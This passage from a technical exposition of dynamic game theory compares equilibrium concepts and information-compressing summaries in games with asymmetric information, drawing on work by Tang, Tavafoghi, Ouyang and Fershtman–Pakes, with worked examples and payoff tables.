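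The payoffs of 0 and 1 remain possible in a summary-based Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can plan to choose each number with probability 1/3 after a theft. Nash equilibrium doesn't require this plan to be optimal, because no theft occurs.

Whether the threat is credible depends on the consistency condition. Player 1 doesn't know player 2's sign, so her theft can't be evidence that the two signs match. The "no signaling what you don't know" condition therefore excludes player 2's beliefs. Watson's 2017 version of plain consistency allows them, because it checks each belief against the one before it and doesn't compare beliefs across the two signs. Under sequential equilibrium, player 1's trembles can't depend on a sign she hasn't seen, so player 2 must draw the same conclusion from the theft whichever sign he has.

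| Equilibrium concept | May player 2's belief after a theft depend on his own sign? | Does unilateral sufficiency preserve all payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Beliefs play no part | Yes |
| Weak PBE | Yes | No |
| Watson's 2017 PBE | Yes | No |
| Battigalli's PBE | No | Yes with two players, conjectured with more |
| Sequential equilibrium | No | Yes |

With two players, Battigalli's PBE is equivalent to sequential equilibrium, which is why the result carries over.

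### Summaries for the earlier models

Tang and colleagues apply both definitions to several models from the literature.

| Game | Each player's summary | Mutually sufficient? | Unilaterally sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the state and all actions | Current state | Yes | Not in general |
| Public actions, no state or private information | Any shared summary of past actions | Yes | Not in general |
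| Strategy-independent beliefs | πₜ and current private information | Yes | Not in general |
| Independent private types, public actions | Full public history and current type | Yes | Yes |

The existence theorem for games with strategy-independent beliefs is therefore a special case of the one for mutually sufficient summaries. The newer theorem also shows that at least one belief-based equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium. But πₜ isn't always unilaterally sufficient, because rivals may respond to public events that it leaves out. In the binary game, for instance, players could use the old state to choose between two equilibria even when it no longer affected their beliefs.

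With independent private types, the summary keeps the whole public history and leaves out only a player's earlier types. In the tenth period of the public-good game with changing costs, a player has 4⁹ possible public histories and 2¹⁰ possible sequences of her own costs, or about 268 million combinations. Leaving out her old costs reduces this to 524,288, but the number still quadruples every period. If costs are permanent, the summary leaves out nothing.

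Shortening the public history by a fixed rule is hard when players signal. Almost any past action could be evidence about a rival's type under some strategies, so a rule that omits it could lose information a player needs. A belief can combine many histories because the analyst already knows which strategies to use to interpret them.

The theorems also don't give a way to solve these games one period at a time. In the existence proof, the strategies for all periods come from a single fixed point, and Tang and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work.

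### Compressing private information as well

Tavafoghi and colleagues keep the public belief but define it over a shorter version of each player's private information, Sₜⁱ, which she can update from period to period. Together with the common information, Sₜⁱ must be as useful as her full private information for predicting rewards and the other players' shorter versions. The players' shorter versions together must also be as useful as their full private information for predicting the next public observation. If player 1 sees the state, player 2 doesn't, and all actions are public, then player 1 needs to keep only the current state and player 2 needs no private information.

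The public belief πₜ is then a distribution over the state and every player's Sₜⁱ. In a sufficient-information-based PBE, each player's strategy depends only on πₜ and her own Sₜⁱ. This concept generalizes CIB-PBE. As with CIB-PBE, the analyst solves for the strategies and the belief update together in each period.

A team loses nothing by compressing information in this way, but in a game the compression can remove equilibria. Tavafoghi and colleagues give the following game as an example. Two players play it twice, see each other's actions and have no private information. Each entry gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

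| Player 2's action | Player 1 chooses U | Player 1 chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| L | 8, 3 | 0, 1 |
| M | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| R | 2, 10 | 0, 0 |

There is nothing to form beliefs about, so players who use only πₜ and Sₜⁱ must play a one-period equilibrium in each period. L is never a best reply in a single period, so player 1 can't get more than 2 per period, or 4 in total.

With memory, the players can choose U and L first. If player 2 chooses L, they choose U and R in the second period; otherwise they choose D and M. Player 2 gets 13 from this plan. If he chose R in the first period instead, he would get 10 and then 2. Player 1 gets 10, far more than 4.

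Tavafoghi and colleagues consider such arrangements fragile. They estimate that this one survives only if players misread each other's actions with probability at most 1/5, but the true limit is lower. If each player gets a private reading of the other's action, the arrangement fails at any positive probability of error. Player 1 expects L, so if she reads anything else, she should assume the reading is wrong. She would then expect R next and choose U instead of punishing player 2. If both players see the same reading, and the two wrong readings are equally likely, the limit is 1/12.

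### When actions are hidden

Hidden actions make private information grow faster, since each player has to remember what she did as well as what she saw. Ouyang and colleagues (2023) compress this information with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on strategies. The compressed version must predict the state and the other players' compressed information as well as the full information does. But beliefs based on the common information still depend on strategies.

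Suppose everyone expects player 1 to service a machine, but only she knows whether she did. The machine breaks down with probability 0.1 if she serviced it and 0.4 if she didn't. Everyone then sees it break down. An ordinary public belief would still assign probability 1 to her having serviced it. If she secretly skipped the service, she couldn't condition that belief on what she did, because it assigns probability zero to her skipping it.

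Ouyang and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a separate public belief for each player. Player 1's version treats her two actions as equally likely, so after the breakdown it gives a probability of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

that she serviced the machine. She can condition this belief on whichever action she really took. Separate beliefs weren't necessary in the games with independent types and public actions, but hidden actions can destroy that independence.

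After a public observation that a player considered impossible, her version gives equal probability to every combination of the state and the players' compressed information. Ouyang and colleagues note that any other distribution would also work. They look only for Nash equilibria, so behaviour after such an observation doesn't have to be credible. Their method works even if the players have no common observations. As with CIB-PBE, the analyst can solve the game backward if every period has a solution. Such an equilibrium exists in their example but may not exist in other games.

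A strategy-dependent summary would be valuable if it were shorter than the public history and still guaranteed an equilibrium. The Alice–Bob game shows that the usual one, which combines the public belief with compressed private information, does not guarantee an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues left open whether any other strategy-dependent summary guarantees an equilibrium or preserves all equilibria.

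### Equilibrium without stated beliefs

In *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information: A Framework for Empirical Work* (2012), the economists Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes model an industry without using beliefs about rivals' types. The firms have lasting private information and maximize discounted profits. For each situation it can recognize, a firm has an estimate of the future profit from each available action, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

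In an experience-based equilibrium, these estimates must be correct in the situations that recur in the long run. A firm doesn't need to know why an action tends to be profitable, or what its rivals' costs are likely to be. An analyst can look for an equilibrium by simulating the industry many times and adjusting the estimates after each period, as in reinforcement learning.

Tang and colleagues use a related idea in their proofs. They show that an analyst can define sequential equilibrium by the values players assign to actions, without mentioning beliefs. Each player chooses only actions with the highest value, and the values are limits of the true expected payoffs as trembles go to zero, which determines them after every history. In an experience-based equilibrium, by contrast, firms' estimates for situations they rarely or never reach can be wrong, so a firm may avoid a profitable action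 because it is too pessimistic about what would follow.

One way to keep the number of situations in the simulation manageable is to let firms remember only recent events. Their strategies may then be optimal only for firms with that much memory, and a firm that remembered more might earn more. If the summaries are mutually sufficient, a longer memory gives a firm no advantage as long as its rivals use only their own summaries.
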